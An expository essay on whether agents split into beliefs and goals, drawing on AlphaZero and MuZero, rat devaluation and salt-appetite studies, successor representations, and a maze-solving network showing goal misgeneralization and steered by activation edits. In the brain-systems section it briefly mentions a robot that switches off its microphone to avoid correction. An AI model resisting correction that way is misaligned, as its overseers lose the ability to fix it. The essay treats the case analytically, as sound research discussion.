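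AlphaZero learns by playing against itself. After each game, training adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)², the squared difference between the result and the value it gave. The average squared error is smallest when v equals the average result, so v estimates

v ≈ P(win) − P(loss).

This forecast is an expected utility, with the scores as the utilities, rather than the chance of winning. A position with a 50% chance of a win, 30% of a draw and 20% of a loss has a value of 0.3, and so does one with a 30% chance of a win and 70% of a draw. The value includes a judgment that a draw is exactly halfway between a win and a loss. AlphaZero's predecessor played Go, where it had only wins and losses to consider, and Silver and colleagues note that it estimated the probability of winning.

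The forecast also depends on who is playing. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes AlphaZero's training as aiming at accurate evaluations that assume optimal play. In practice, AlphaZero learns from the results of games between copies of itself, so an extra knight might be worth a different amount against a beginner.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) studied how the network came to value pieces. They saved copies of it during a million training steps. For each copy, they fitted a formula that predicted v, the network's evaluation of a position, from how many more or fewer pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens one side had than the other. The fitted weights approached the conventional piece values after 128,000 steps. They also tried predicting v from broader concepts used by the chess program Stockfish. Material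 (the pieces each side has) began to predict v at 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility did so from 32,000 steps.

AlphaZero scored results the same way throughout training. Its network started with random parameters and came to favor rooks over knights as results came in, which is what we should expect if the preference is an estimate of results. In 80% of the training games, a side resigned once its value implied an expected score of 5% or less, so a mistaken estimate could cause a loss that partly confirmed it. The other 20% of games ran to the end and could correct such mistakes.

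Before seeing the other results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, looked at 100 games between each pair of successive versions. He thought the version from 16,000 steps had only a crude grasp of material and lost games through bad exchanges, while the version from 32,000 steps had a solid grasp of it. So AlphaZero's play changed along with the fitted weights.

McGrath and colleagues also tried to recover human concepts from activity inside the network using linear formulas called probes. From 64,000 steps onward, a probe of the tenth layer explained more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's total score for a position. They caution that probes show only correlation, so the network might be computing something that usually accompanies a concept instead of the concept itself.

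### What happens when the rules change

If a rook's value is a belief about the game, it should change when the rules change. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) trained a separate AlphaZero from scratch for each of nine variants of chess. In Torpedo chess, pawns can advance two squares from anywhere on the board. In Pawn-sideways chess, they can also step sideways. For each variant, the researchers fitted piece values, with a pawn worth 1, to the results of 10,000 fast games that AlphaZero had played against itself.

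| Rules | Knight | Rook | Queen | Rook's value in knights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 3.05 | 5.63 | 9.50 | 1.85 |
| No castling | 2.97 | 5.02 | 9.49 | 1.69 |
| Stalemate counts as a win | 2.95 | 4.76 | 8.96 | 1.61 |
| Torpedo | 2.25 | 3.58 | 7.12 | 1.59 |
| Pawn-sideways | 1.80 | 2.99 | 5.92 | 1.66 |

Suppose a player can give up a rook for a knight and two pawns. This is an even trade by the beginner's count. By the fitted values, the player loses about 0.6 of a pawn in ordinary chess but gains about 0.7 in Torpedo and 0.8 in Pawn-sideways.

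Part of the change in the table comes from the unit of measurement, as it did with the two currencies. Pawns are more useful in Torpedo, so the other pieces are worth fewer of them. Measured in knights, a rook's value falls only from 1.85 to 1.59, while a pawn's rises from 0.33 to 0.44. A rook is worth more than a knight in all nine variants, but the ratios between pieces change whatever the unit, so the rules do affect which trades are good.

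Torpedo and Pawn-sideways change only how pawns move and keep ordinary chess's standard of success. The piece values are therefore knowledge by the criterion that separated knowledge from goals in shaped rewards. The evidence has two gaps. Tomašev and colleagues fitted their values to game results, not to the network's own output, although training pushes that output toward the results. They also trained a separate network for each variant, so their study shows that AlphaZero's learning process responds to the rules, not that a finished network does.

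A network's parameters are fixed once training ends. If an engineer then switched the program's rules to Torpedo chess, its search would simulate the new pawn moves correctly, but the network's value estimates would stay out of date until it had more training. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, makes a similar distinction between a learning method and what it learns. The same method works for chess and Go, but a network trained on chess can't play Go well.

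One variant changes the goal instead of the facts. In ordinary chess, if the player to move has no legal move and isn't in check, the game is a draw by stalemate. In the variant, whoever forces stalemate wins. The legal moves stay the same, but the rook's fitted value falls from 5.63 to 4.76. This drop is only weak evidence that the goal affects piece values, because banning castling also lowers the rook's value to 5.02, and Tomašev and colleagues describe the values in both variants as similar to those in ordinary chess. Still, v estimates the score, so it has to change for some positions when the scoring does, and a piece's value is a fact about the game only relative to what counts as winning.

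AlphaZero's games also give some direct evidence that it doesn't want pieces for their own sake. In a variant that lets players capture their own pieces, about 1% of these captures removed the player's own queen. According to Tomašev and colleagues, most of these queen captures were unnecessary and came in positions AlphaZero was already winning, where it had no incentive to win quickly. A program with a final goal of having queens would have kept them. Similarly, when stalemate counted as a win and so scored the same as checkmate, AlphaZero often forced stalemate where it could have given checkmate.

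### A model shaped by the score

AlphaZero's world model doesn't depend on its goal, because engineers wrote the rules into it. DeepMind's later program MuZero has to learn its world model. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three learned functions:

- A representation function turns the board into a hidden state, which is a large array of numbers.
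- A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
- A prediction function takes a hidden state and estimates its value and the probability of each move.

During training, MuZero runs its dynamics function through five moves from a real game, then adjusts all three functions to reduce their errors in predicting rewards, values and choices of move. Chess has no rewards before the end of the game, so the researchers left out the reward errors. The entire chess model therefore learned only from the results of games and the moves that the search preferred. Nothing required a hidden state to match the position on the board. Even so, MuZero played chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as AlphaZero, and played Go slightly better.

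| | Handwritten count | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | A score for checkmate in the code | A result scored by the supplied rules | A result reported by the game |
| What predicts the next position | Supplied rules | Supplied rules | Learned dynamics function |
| What holds a rook's value | Fixed weights | Value network | Learned value function |
| What changes if pawns move differently | A programmer edits the rules and retunes the weights | An engineer edits the rules and the network retrains | All three learned functions retrain |

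Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a precise account of what such a model has to get right. For a policy π and a function v that gives each state a value, a model's one-step estimate of how good it is to be in state s is

T_π v(s) = E[r + γ · v(s′)],

the average of the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same estimate for every combination.

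The two positions with a value of 0.3 show that a model can give the right value with the wrong probabilities. Suppose a move really leads to a 50% chance of a win, 30% of a draw and 20% of a loss, but a model predicts a 30% chance of a win and 70% of a draw. All three probabilities are wrong, but the value is right under ordinary scoring, so a program that used the model to choose moves would choose just as well. Rescaling keeps the product of probability and utility the same for each state, while value equivalence requires only that the sum of these products be the same.

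Now suppose a tournament awards 3 points for a win, 1 for a draw and 0 for a loss. The true chances are worth 1.8 points, but the model's are worth 1.6. If the model had to give the right value under both scoring systems, only the true chances would work, since the three probabilities must also add up to 1. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that fewer models remain value equivalent to the true one as we add policies and functions, and that only the true model is left if we include every policy and every function. They also show that with n states, a actions, m independent policies and k independent functions, the set of remaining transition models has dimension at most n(na − mk), provided the rewards are known. This bound is zero when m = a and k = n.

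As He and colleagues explain, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) shows that reducing a simplified version of MuZero's training error also limits how far the model can be from value equivalence. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the resulting model a "task-relevant misspecification", meaning that it is right about value even where it is wrong about what the agent would observe.

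MuZero's model therefore depends on its goal, but that doesn't mean the model is part of the goal. A road map for truck drivers leaves out footpaths because of what truck drivers want, but it can still be right or wrong about the roads. The more serious difficulty is that training for value can leave a model with false predictions as well as missing ones, without any error in the values to reveal them. MuZero's model might not reliably predict anything about the results of a position beyond the expected score.

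### Unfamiliar policies and new goals

He and his colleagues measured how far MuZero's model can be trusted when the policy changes. They trained dozens of agents on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a simulated spacecraft, and playing the video game Breakout. They compared the rewards the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards those actions earned.

For the agents' own policies, the model was very accurate over short sequences, but its errors grew with length, even within the 5 to 10 steps used in training. It was less accurate for sequences that an agent was less likely to choose. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training also made large errors in evaluating the better policies the same agents learned later. Planning with such a model may therefore fail to identify a good policy as good, even when that policy is among those considered.

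To see what the model could contribute alone, the researchers removed the learned policy that normally guides MuZero's search and replaced its learned value estimates with random continuations inside the model. This search worked to some extent for the pole, but much worse than a search using the true dynamics, and it failed completely for the spacecraft and Breakout.

By contrast, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that in Go, search with MuZero's model was as good as AlphaZero's search with perfect rules, even when MuZero had 10 seconds per move, about 100 times as long as in training. The two findings are compatible. In Go, MuZero's learned policy guided the search, and He and colleagues found that this guidance keeps the search near actions for which the model is more accurate. He and colleagues' experiments didn't include any board games, so MuZero's model of Go may simply be better.

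Their experiments changed the policy but never the reward, so they are only indirect evidence about new goals. A new goal usually requires a new policy, and the model is least accurate under new policies. It also requires the model to predict values it was never trained to predict. If stalemate became a win, a MuZero that had learned to treat stalemate like any other draw might need to relearn its model as well as its values, even though the rules for moving pieces would be the same.

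Other programs learn their world models by predicting observations, such as the next image on a screen. He and colleagues give the Dreamer programs as an example. Such a model may also learn to predict rewards, but it has to predict what the agent will see whether or not that affects the reward, so it can keep details that matter only for some later goal. The drawback is that it uses much of its capacity on details that may never matter. He and colleagues suggest that the richer training signal might help these models generalize when data are scarce, but they left the comparison for later work. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) notes that MuZero doesn't necessarily generalize perfectly on its own. The 2026 survey describes the trade-off similarly, noting that a small model can be good enough for a limited set of policies and value functions but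 inadequate for generating observations.

An agent's goal affects which observations it collects, so a model trained only to predict those observations still depends partly on the goal. In games between strong players, for example, a queen is rarely left undefended for no reason. A model that learned chess from those games might make poor predictions about such positions, even if reward played no part in its training.

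### What the engineers' names establish

The names engineers give a program's parts reflect what each part learns from and which parts they can replace separately. In AlphaZero, an engineer can make stalemate a win without changing how any piece moves, or let pawns move sideways without changing the value of a win. This is good evidence for a split in the causal sense, with the game's result as the final goal and the value of a rook as a belief about how to achieve it. A name alone would not be enough, because an engineer could use potential-based shaping to add a bonus for rooks to the reward without changing which policy is best. Calling that bonus "reward" would not make rooks a final goal.

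The names also don't show what a part has learned. AlphaZero's engineers designed its search to simulate moves, but McGrath and colleagues found that its network also looks ahead to some extent. Probes could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate. The researchers also examined the positions where their probe for Stockfish's score was most wrong. In all 12 of those where the probe was too favorable to White, White could capture Black's queen.

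They attribute this to differences in how the programs search. Stockfish's search continues through a series of captures before it evaluates the position, so its evaluation function doesn't need to anticipate them. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange of queens, so its network has to anticipate what comes next. One program can therefore use search to work out the same fact about the next few moves that another includes in its evaluation.

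MuZero's learned policy is harder to classify as belief or goal. It learns to imitate the moves that the search prefers, and Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero played Atari video games well even when it chose actions using this policy alone. The policy could store a tendency to capture rooks as a habit, without an estimate of the result.

MuZero, once it has learned chess, is the clearest case in which engineers' names for a program's parts don't pick out a goal inside it. When AlphaZero's search reaches the end of a simulated game, it uses the result given by the rules, but MuZero's search uses its own learned value even there. The finished program therefore has no separate part that scores a win. We could describe its value function as a forecast of the result or as a measure of what the program wants, and both descriptions would predict the same moves. The reason to call it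 a forecast is that training fitted it to results and would refit it if the rules changed, but this reason depends on counting the training process as part of the agent.

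## Rats that suddenly want salt, and separate systems for prediction and reward

Nobody designed or labeled the parts of a rat's brain, so researchers have to infer what they do by changing one thing about the rat and watching what else changes. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, changed how badly rats needed salt.

Researchers trained 12 rats in a chamber where metal levers slid out of the walls. When one lever appeared, with its own sound, a tube squirted salt solution into the rat's mouth. The solution was three times as salty as seawater, and it disgusted the rats. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. The squirts came regardless of what the rats did. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever, but they turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed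 themselves against the opposite wall.

One night, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that produce a strong appetite for salt, a state the rats had never been in before. The next day the levers appeared without any liquid, so the rats had no chance to discover that strong salt now tasted good. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, then sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, while their behavior toward the other two levers didn't change. Several days later, when their sodium levels were normal again, the rats were much less attracted to the lever, although they hadn't tasted the strong solution since.

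### A fixed prediction with a new value

The injections gave the rats no evidence about levers. The natural explanation is that the rats still expected a salty taste after the salt lever, but the value of that taste had changed. If they had learned only that the lever was bad, they would have kept avoiding it. Dayan and Berridge (2014) conclude in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* that the rats must have predicted the saltiness itself as well as its past unpleasantness.

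A formula that Robinson and Berridge use shows why. Leaving aside later rewards, it turns a lever's learned value r into r + log κ, where κ is 1 in the rat's usual state and larger when the rat lacks salt. If r is −2 and log κ is 5, the lever's value rises to 3. But adding 5 to every lever's value would also have made the third lever attractive. The addition has to apply only to cues for salt, so something in the rat must link the lever to salt. Dayan and Berridge accept that the formula describes the change without explaining how the brain produces it. The rats had only unpleasant memories of strong salt, so they couldn't have remembered its new value.

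It is less clear that the rats' final goals changed. Suppose a rat's body has a target sodium level of 100, a squirt of salt raises the level by 10, and the reward is however much the squirt reduces the distance from the target. The same rule then gives a reward of −10 when the rat's level is 100 and a reward of 10 when it is 80. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* models salt appetite in a similar way, by giving a reinforcement learner a "drive function" that tracks how far the body is from its normal balance. On this description, the rat always wanted balanced sodium, and the injections changed a fact about its body. We could also say that the rat wants pleasant tastes for their own sake and that the injections changed which tastes it likes. The experiment fits both descriptions, and both include a separate prediction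 that the lever means salt.

Robinson and Berridge also measured a marker of brain activity in 21 other rats. In the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, activity rose most in salt-deficient rats that saw the salt lever, and less in salt-deficient rats that saw no lever. This region might combine predictions with bodily needs, but activity alone doesn't show what a region contributes. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that inactivating the nucleus accumbens reduced rats' motivation for salt, but blocking its receptors for dopamine, a chemical often linked to reward, had no effect on salt appetite.

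### Actions that continue after the food is spoiled

Older experiments instead made animals dislike a food they had liked. *Investigating habits* describes an early one by Adams, in which rats learned to press a lever for food. Adams then paired the food with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, until the rats had an aversion to it. When the rats could press the lever again, no food came, so they couldn't learn from new experience that pressing led to something unpleasant. Moderately trained rats pressed less. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* recounts that Adams found that rats with much more training kept pressing. Psychologists call the first kind of behavior goal-directed and the second habitual.

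Balleine and Dickinson used two tests, which *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* treats as the definition of goal-directed behavior. In one, the experimenter changes a fact by starting to deliver the food whether or not the animal presses a lever. A goal-directed animal then presses less because pressing no longer makes a difference. The other test, called outcome devaluation, changes what the food is worth to the animal. The animal learns to press a lever for pellets and pull a chain for sugar water, then has its fill of one before choosing between the two actions.

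Experiments that devalue a food by feeding it to an animal need a control, since a full animal might do less of everything. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), mice pressed a lever to earn one flavor of a liquid food. They could fill up on that flavor before one test and on a different flavor before another. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavor they had worked for than after filling up on the other, although they had eaten similar amounts both times.

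### One number in place of two

Suppose pressing a lever yields food 80% of the time and the food is worth 10. An animal that stores both figures values pressing at 0.8 · 10 = 8. If the food then makes it ill and its value drops to −5, the value of pressing falls to −4, and the animal stops. An animal with a habit may have stored only the 8, which researchers call a cached value. Chess programs learn values of the same kind.

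A cached value of 8 could have come from an 80% chance of something worth 10 or a 50% chance of something worth 16. In the insurance example, only an observer had trouble separating the wife's probability from her utility, and she may well have had both. A cached value is already the product of the two, and neither needs to exist anywhere in the animal.

A cached value responds to experience. Suppose it starts at 8 and moves halfway toward the latest result each time the animal presses a lever. If the lever breaks, the value falls to 4, then to 2. It falls the same way if the lever still works but the food has become worthless to the animal. The first change is in the facts and the second is in what the animal likes, so we can't classify the value as a belief or a utility by seeing whether it responds to experience.

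The evidence for habits is less clear than this account suggests. According to *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, many studies have found that actions stay sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five experiments, run between 2011 and 2016, that failed to produce habits in people through repetition. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that if the devaluation is too weak, researchers will mistake goal-directed actions for habits. In that case, the person may keep working for the food because they still quite like it.

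Dayan and Berridge suggest another way an action could look like a habit. With long training, an animal's prediction might lose detail, so that it expects "juicy pleasant food" where it once expected watermelon. If watermelon then makes it ill, the vaguer prediction still motivates it. The animal has a belief about what its action will bring, but the belief is too coarse for the illness to affect it. An action that survives devaluation is therefore evidence of a cached value, but not proof. We could tell a coarse belief from a cached value by giving the animal information that bears on the whole category. In Dayan and Berridge's example, a person walking through London smells food they can't identify and feels hungry. If they have read that London's street food is unhygienic, the smell may tempt them less, which a cached value for the smell couldn't explain.

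### Expected visits, stored apart from reward

Between a cached value and a full model of the environment there is a compromise called the successor representation, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993. For each pair of states, it stores M(s, s′), the number of future visits to s′ that the agent expects when it starts from s, with later visits discounted. It stores the reward r(s′) of each state separately. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* explains that the value of a state is then the sum of expected visits times rewards:

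V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) · r(s′).

Suppose a rat lives in two rooms. Room A has a little water, worth 2 per step, and room B has cheese, worth 10 per step. The rat always goes from A to B and then stays there. The discount factor is 0.5. Starting in A, the rat expects one visit to A, then 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1 discounted visit to B. Starting in B, it expects no visits to A and 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 discounted visits to B. So V(A) = 1 · 2 + 1 · 10 = 12, and V(B) = 2 · 10 = 20.

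Suppose the rat learns that the cheese has spoiled and is worth −4. The successor representation immediately gives A a new value of 2 − 4 = −2. Suppose instead that the cheese is fine, but the rat sees someone shut the door between the rooms. It will now stay in A, where it can expect two discounted visits to the water, worth 4 in total. But the stored visits will still include the trip to B until the rat has spent some time in A with the door shut.

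| What the rat stores | V(A) at first | After the cheese spoils | After the door shuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cached value | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Expected visits and rewards | 12 | −2 | 12 |
| A full model and rewards | 12 | −2 | 4 |

A rat with a successor representation stores where it expects to go separately from how good each place is, and rescaling can't easily hide the division between them. Doubling all the expected visits to B and halving the value of cheese would leave V(A) and V(B) unchanged. But the visits from each room have to add up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, because the rat is always somewhere. After the doubling, they would add up to 3 from A and 4 from B. Anyone who could read the table and knew that it counted visits could therefore reject the rescaled version.

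But the expected visits depend on the rat's old goal as well as on the rooms. *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* (2025) calls the successor representation a "world model", but it also depends on the agent's policy. The rat expects to go to B because it has always gone there, and it went there because it liked the cheese. Once the cheese has spoiled, the rat could stay in A and drink water worth 4. But its stored visits give A a value of −2, so it might avoid A.

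### How people adjust to changed rewards and changed routes

A full model should let people adjust equally well to new rewards and new routes, while a successor representation should make it easier to adjust to new rewards. To test this, researchers had 58 people play 20 short games. In each game, people first learned two sequences of three images, one of which ended in a larger reward. They then saw only the later parts of the sequences, with one of two changes. In some games, the final rewards had swapped places. In others, the rewards were the same, but each middle image now led to the other sequence's ending. Either change made the other starting image the better one. The researchers then asked people which starting image they preferred, though they hadn't seen either one since the change.

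People changed their preferences more when the rewards had swapped than when the routes had. Even so, their preferences changed much more after a change of route than in control games where nothing had changed. They also answered more slowly after a change of route. Cached values alone would have produced no adjustment in either case. A successor representation combined with a full model could fit the results, and people may use the full model when the stored visits are out of date.

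The researchers designed a second experiment partly to rule out the possibility that people simply find rewards easier to learn than routes. People chose their own way through the rooms of a castle, and in one condition, new rewards made a different choice best halfway through. Like the rat that should have stayed in room A, they only had to learn about rewards, but their expectations about which rooms they would visit were now wrong. The researchers concluded from both experiments that people use something like a successor representation.

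Other tasks give different results. In a 2026 study of people navigating mazes, *Adaptive integration of model-based and model-free strategies in human reinforcement learning*, successor representations explained behavior less well than mixtures of cached values and planning. People may store knowledge in different forms for different tasks, so one experiment can't show how a person divides into beliefs and utilities in general.

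### Values in the way an agent divides up the possibilities

Someone has to decide what counts as one state in the rat's table of visits. If fresh and spoiled cheese are the same state, the rat can't give them different values. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that in humans and other animals this division into states is part of what the agent values.

The main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now a committed atheist. She no longer thinks mixing meat and dairy matters. Yet when she plans lunch, she still asks herself "should I have meat or dairy?", and she would sometimes choose a different meal if she asked "spicy or not?" instead. Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent, because she has given up her old values in one sense and kept them in another.

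The opposing view is that such divisions merely reflect values located elsewhere, which is true of some artificial agents. Suppose an engineer builds one robot to find its way through hedge mazes and another to trim the hedges, and gives each the division of the possibilities most useful for its task. The first needs a floor plan, and the second needs the heights of the hedges. We could guess the robots' goals from these divisions, but the engineer derived them from the robots' rewards, so they add nothing to those rewards. Aronowitz replies that human divisions have other sources, such as past values, culture and language, so we can't derive them from people's present rewards. For example, French speakers watching a film are more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when someone changes direction, which fits a difference in how the two languages describe motion.

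This shows that the divisions are partly independent of present rewards, but not that they are values. Seeing a turn as a new event doesn't make a French speaker care about turns. Aronowitz's stronger argument is about how people should resolve a mismatch between how they divide things up and what they care about. Zaid has no interest in birds, but after spending a lot of time with his bird-loving brother, he starts to make plans in terms that matter to birds. On Aronowitz's view, this gives him some reason to start caring about birds. If his way of dividing things up were only a description, the only reasonable option would be to drop it. Aronowitz admits being unsure whether this verdict about Zaid is intuitive.

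Another of Aronowitz's examples seems to favor the opposing view. Hamza always picks the option he thinks is best for birds. When he buys windows, he compares single panes with double panes, though he knows a visible coating matters more. If a friend reminded him about coatings and he changed his order at once, it would be simpler to say that he cared about birds all along and had overlooked something. If he shrugged, it would be better to call him ambivalent. A division that disappears as soon as someone points out a relevant fact behaves like part of a belief. Masha's division might survive any number of reminders, and could then be either a value or a habit of thought.

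Aronowitz applies the argument only to agents with limited computing power. An ideal agent of the kind Jeffrey described would reach the same evaluation however it divided the possibilities. Dayan and Berridge's idea about vague predictions illustrates how the division can matter for less ideal agents. After falling ill, a rat's willingness to work for watermelon can depend on whether it predicts watermelon or just juicy food, even if its likes and dislikes are the same in both cases.

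### A reward system in the brain

On one view of the brain, separate systems handle prediction and reward. A learning system, which includes the cortex, builds a model of the world during the animal's life. A steering system, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate and determines what is rewarding. The salt experiment fits this view well. The learning system predicts salt when the lever appears, and the steering system, which monitors the body's sodium, now makes salt rewarding. Dayan and Berridge report that rats without a neocortex can still revalue what they have learned when they come to need salt. This partly supports the view, because it shows that the new value doesn't have to come from the cortex. But the learned association with salt doesn't have to come from the cortex either, so the boundary between prediction and reward can't be the edge of the cortex.

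Even if brains do contain a separate reward system, it may not hold the animal's final goals. On this view, the learning system also has a value function, which starts as an estimate of future reward but can come to work as a goal. If it were only a belief about future reward, people should welcome anything that made it more accurate, and they should find a plan to stimulate their own reward system directly very appealing, but many people dislike that idea. Similarly, a parent who thinks that reading nihilist philosophy might make them stop caring about their children has a reason not to read it. The parent is protecting their present values from change, as a robot does when it switches off its microphone to avoid correction. Separating prediction from reward therefore doesn't settle whether to count the rewards or the learned values as utilities.

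The evidence for a division between beliefs and values in rats comes from changing one thing and finding that another stays the same. After the injections, the rats treated salt differently, but they still distinguished the salt lever from the other two. A skeptic could object that the brain consists of neurons and synapses, and that nothing about a synapse shows whether it belongs to a belief or a value. That is true of single synapses, but it doesn't follow for whole systems. A computer running AlphaZero uses the rules of chess, even though no single transistor in it is a rule.

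The skeptic has a better case with habits. The lecture slides *We Need a Shared Understanding* describe a habit as a link between a stimulus and an action, which gets stronger when a reward follows. Whether the action occurs depends on the strength of this link, not on any belief about the outcome or desire for it. The slides conclude that decision theory can't tell us what beliefs and desires are, since it would attribute them even to an animal acting from habit. This is a good objection to inferring beliefs and desires from choices alone. But goal-directed actions may still come from separate beliefs and desires, and the slides' own description of such actions includes both.

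### A split for some actions and not for others

The same animal can respond to devaluation in one way and ignore it in another. Dayan and Berridge discuss a 2004 experiment by Holland, in which rats were trained for a long time before their food lost its value. When a cue for that food appeared, the rats put their heads into the food dish less often than before, but they still worked harder at the lever that used to earn the food. If the persistent effort comes from a cached value, there is a definite split between belief and utility behind the rats' visits to the dish, but not behind their work at the lever. Dayan and Berridge prefer to say that a detailed prediction guides the visits and a vague one guides the lever work. Both actions would then have a split, but with different beliefs.

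Salt produces a similar contrast. Robinson and Berridge note that in earlier experiments, salt-deficient rats failed to perform actions that would have earned them salt until they had tasted it in their new state. Rats didn't need that taste to approach a lever that signaled salt. One explanation is that the trained actions depended on remembered values of salt, which were all bad. Another, which Dayan and Berridge attribute to Daw and colleagues (2005), is that the rats could work out salt's new value but were unsure of it, so they followed an old habit until tasting the salt resolved the uncertainty. If so, the split existed all along but didn't affect what the rats did.

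On the causal reading, then, an agent can have a correct split between beliefs and utilities for one action and none for another. If a rat keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer eats, an observer would reach one answer from its pressing and another from its behavior at the dish. To assign a single split to the whole animal, the observer would have to decide which of its actions count.

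## A maze-solving network whose edited signal could be a belief or a goal

Researchers can only record or disrupt parts of a rat's brain, but they can read and change any number inside an artificial neural network. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) did this with a network that steers a mouse through mazes containing a piece of cheese. The network is small and old by today's standards, but it offers an unusually simple case where a known change inside an agent could be a change in its beliefs or its goals.

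Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning. At each step it receives a picture of the whole maze and assigns a probability to moving up, down, left or right, or staying put. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When researchers later put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top right. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, because the system competently pursues something its designers didn't intend. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which uses a rebuilt version of the maze, traces the idea for such a task to a 2019 proposal by Evan Hubinger.

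Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the mouse comes to a fork between the cheese and the top right corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A formula based on three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would reach it. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, ignoring walls. That distance wouldn't matter to a mouse that cared only about reaching the cheese quickly, because the walls determine how long the walk takes.

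### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

About halfway through the network, the numbers it computes form 128 grids of 16 by 16, called channels. The researchers looked through them and found eleven that track the cheese. In channel 55, for example, the numbers are positive near the cheese and negative elsewhere, and the positive patch moves when the cheese does.

To check what these channels carry, the researchers ran the network on one maze while copying in the eleven channels' values from another. This changed the most likely action at the fork 40% of the time when the cheese was in different places in the two mazes, but only 11% of the time when it was in the same place. The channels therefore seem to affect the mouse mainly by carrying the cheese's location, though they must carry some other information too.

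The researchers then set one number in channel 55 to 5.5 and left the other 32,767 numbers in that layer unchanged. The mouse often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

The study didn't measure how often the mouse reached the target square, so it is hard to say how often the edit worked. For each target square, the researchers took the probability of the correct action at every step of the direct route and calculated the geometric mean, a kind of average. In 13-by-13 mazes with the cheese removed, this averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. At 0.647 per step, the mouse would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move about 1% of the time, though it could make wrong moves and still arrive. In a comment on the team's earlier blog post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*,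 one of the researchers guessed that edits would succeed about 50% of the time for the top left of a large maze and 14% for the bottom right.

Moving the real cheese steered the mouse better than any of the edits did, so the network must also respond to the cheese in ways that don't go through the eleven channels.

### A false belief or a new place to want

Another commenter on the blog post asked why the researchers had described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation, when it might encode a belief about where the cheese is. If it does, the edit gave the mouse a false belief, and the mouse wanted cheese as much as before. The mouse would walk to the same square if the channel instead marked a place to go and the edit had given it a new goal.

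A thermostat can have the same ambiguity. Suppose it turns on the heating whenever its thermometer reads below 70 degrees. Turning the dial up to 80 has the same effect on the heating as making the thermometer read ten degrees too low. But if a display on the wall also shows the thermometer's reading, only the thermometer error will change the display. We can tell a false reading from a new target by checking something else that uses the reading.

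Channel 55 follows the visible cheese, as a belief about the cheese should. The channel therefore responds to evidence, but a signal for the place to go would follow the cheese too. During training, the cheese was always the place to go, so the network did not need to represent the cheese's location and the place to go separately.

A network with two tasks could provide a better test. Suppose we trained a mouse to approach the cheese when a light is green and avoid it when the light is red, and then edited a cheese-tracking channel at a square we chose. If the channel represents where the cheese is, the edit should attract the mouse to that square under the green light and repel it under the red one. If the channel represents where to go, the edit should attract the mouse under both lights. Mini and colleagues' mouse has only one task, so we can't run this test on it.

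They found that later layers use different cheese-tracking channels in different ways, though they didn't yet understand how. One of them gave this as the main reason for calling the channels motivational, since each seemed to encourage the mouse to pursue the cheese under slightly different conditions. But two drivers can use the same map for different journeys without the map being part of what either driver wants.

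Another of their experiments favors the belief reading. They recorded the layer's activity with and without cheese in the maze, and subtracted the difference from the activity at every step. The mouse then mostly ignored the cheese, and in many mazes it behaved just as if the cheese weren't there. The same subtraction worked in a different maze only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. If the subtraction had reduced the mouse's desire for cheese, it should have worked wherever the cheese was. Adding the difference instead had no effect, which makes sense if the network could already detect the cheese well. However, this experiment changed the whole layer, so it is only indirect evidence about channel 55.

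When the mouse arrives and finds nothing, we can't tell from what it does next whether the edited signal was a belief or a goal. A mouse with a false belief should correct it and look elsewhere, while a mouse that wanted to be there should stay, but this network has no memory. It computes channel 55 afresh from each picture, and the researchers applied their edit every time, so the edited signal would persist after the mouse arrived only because they kept reapplying it. If they stopped, the channel would immediately go back to tracking the visible cheese, whether it represented a belief or a goal.

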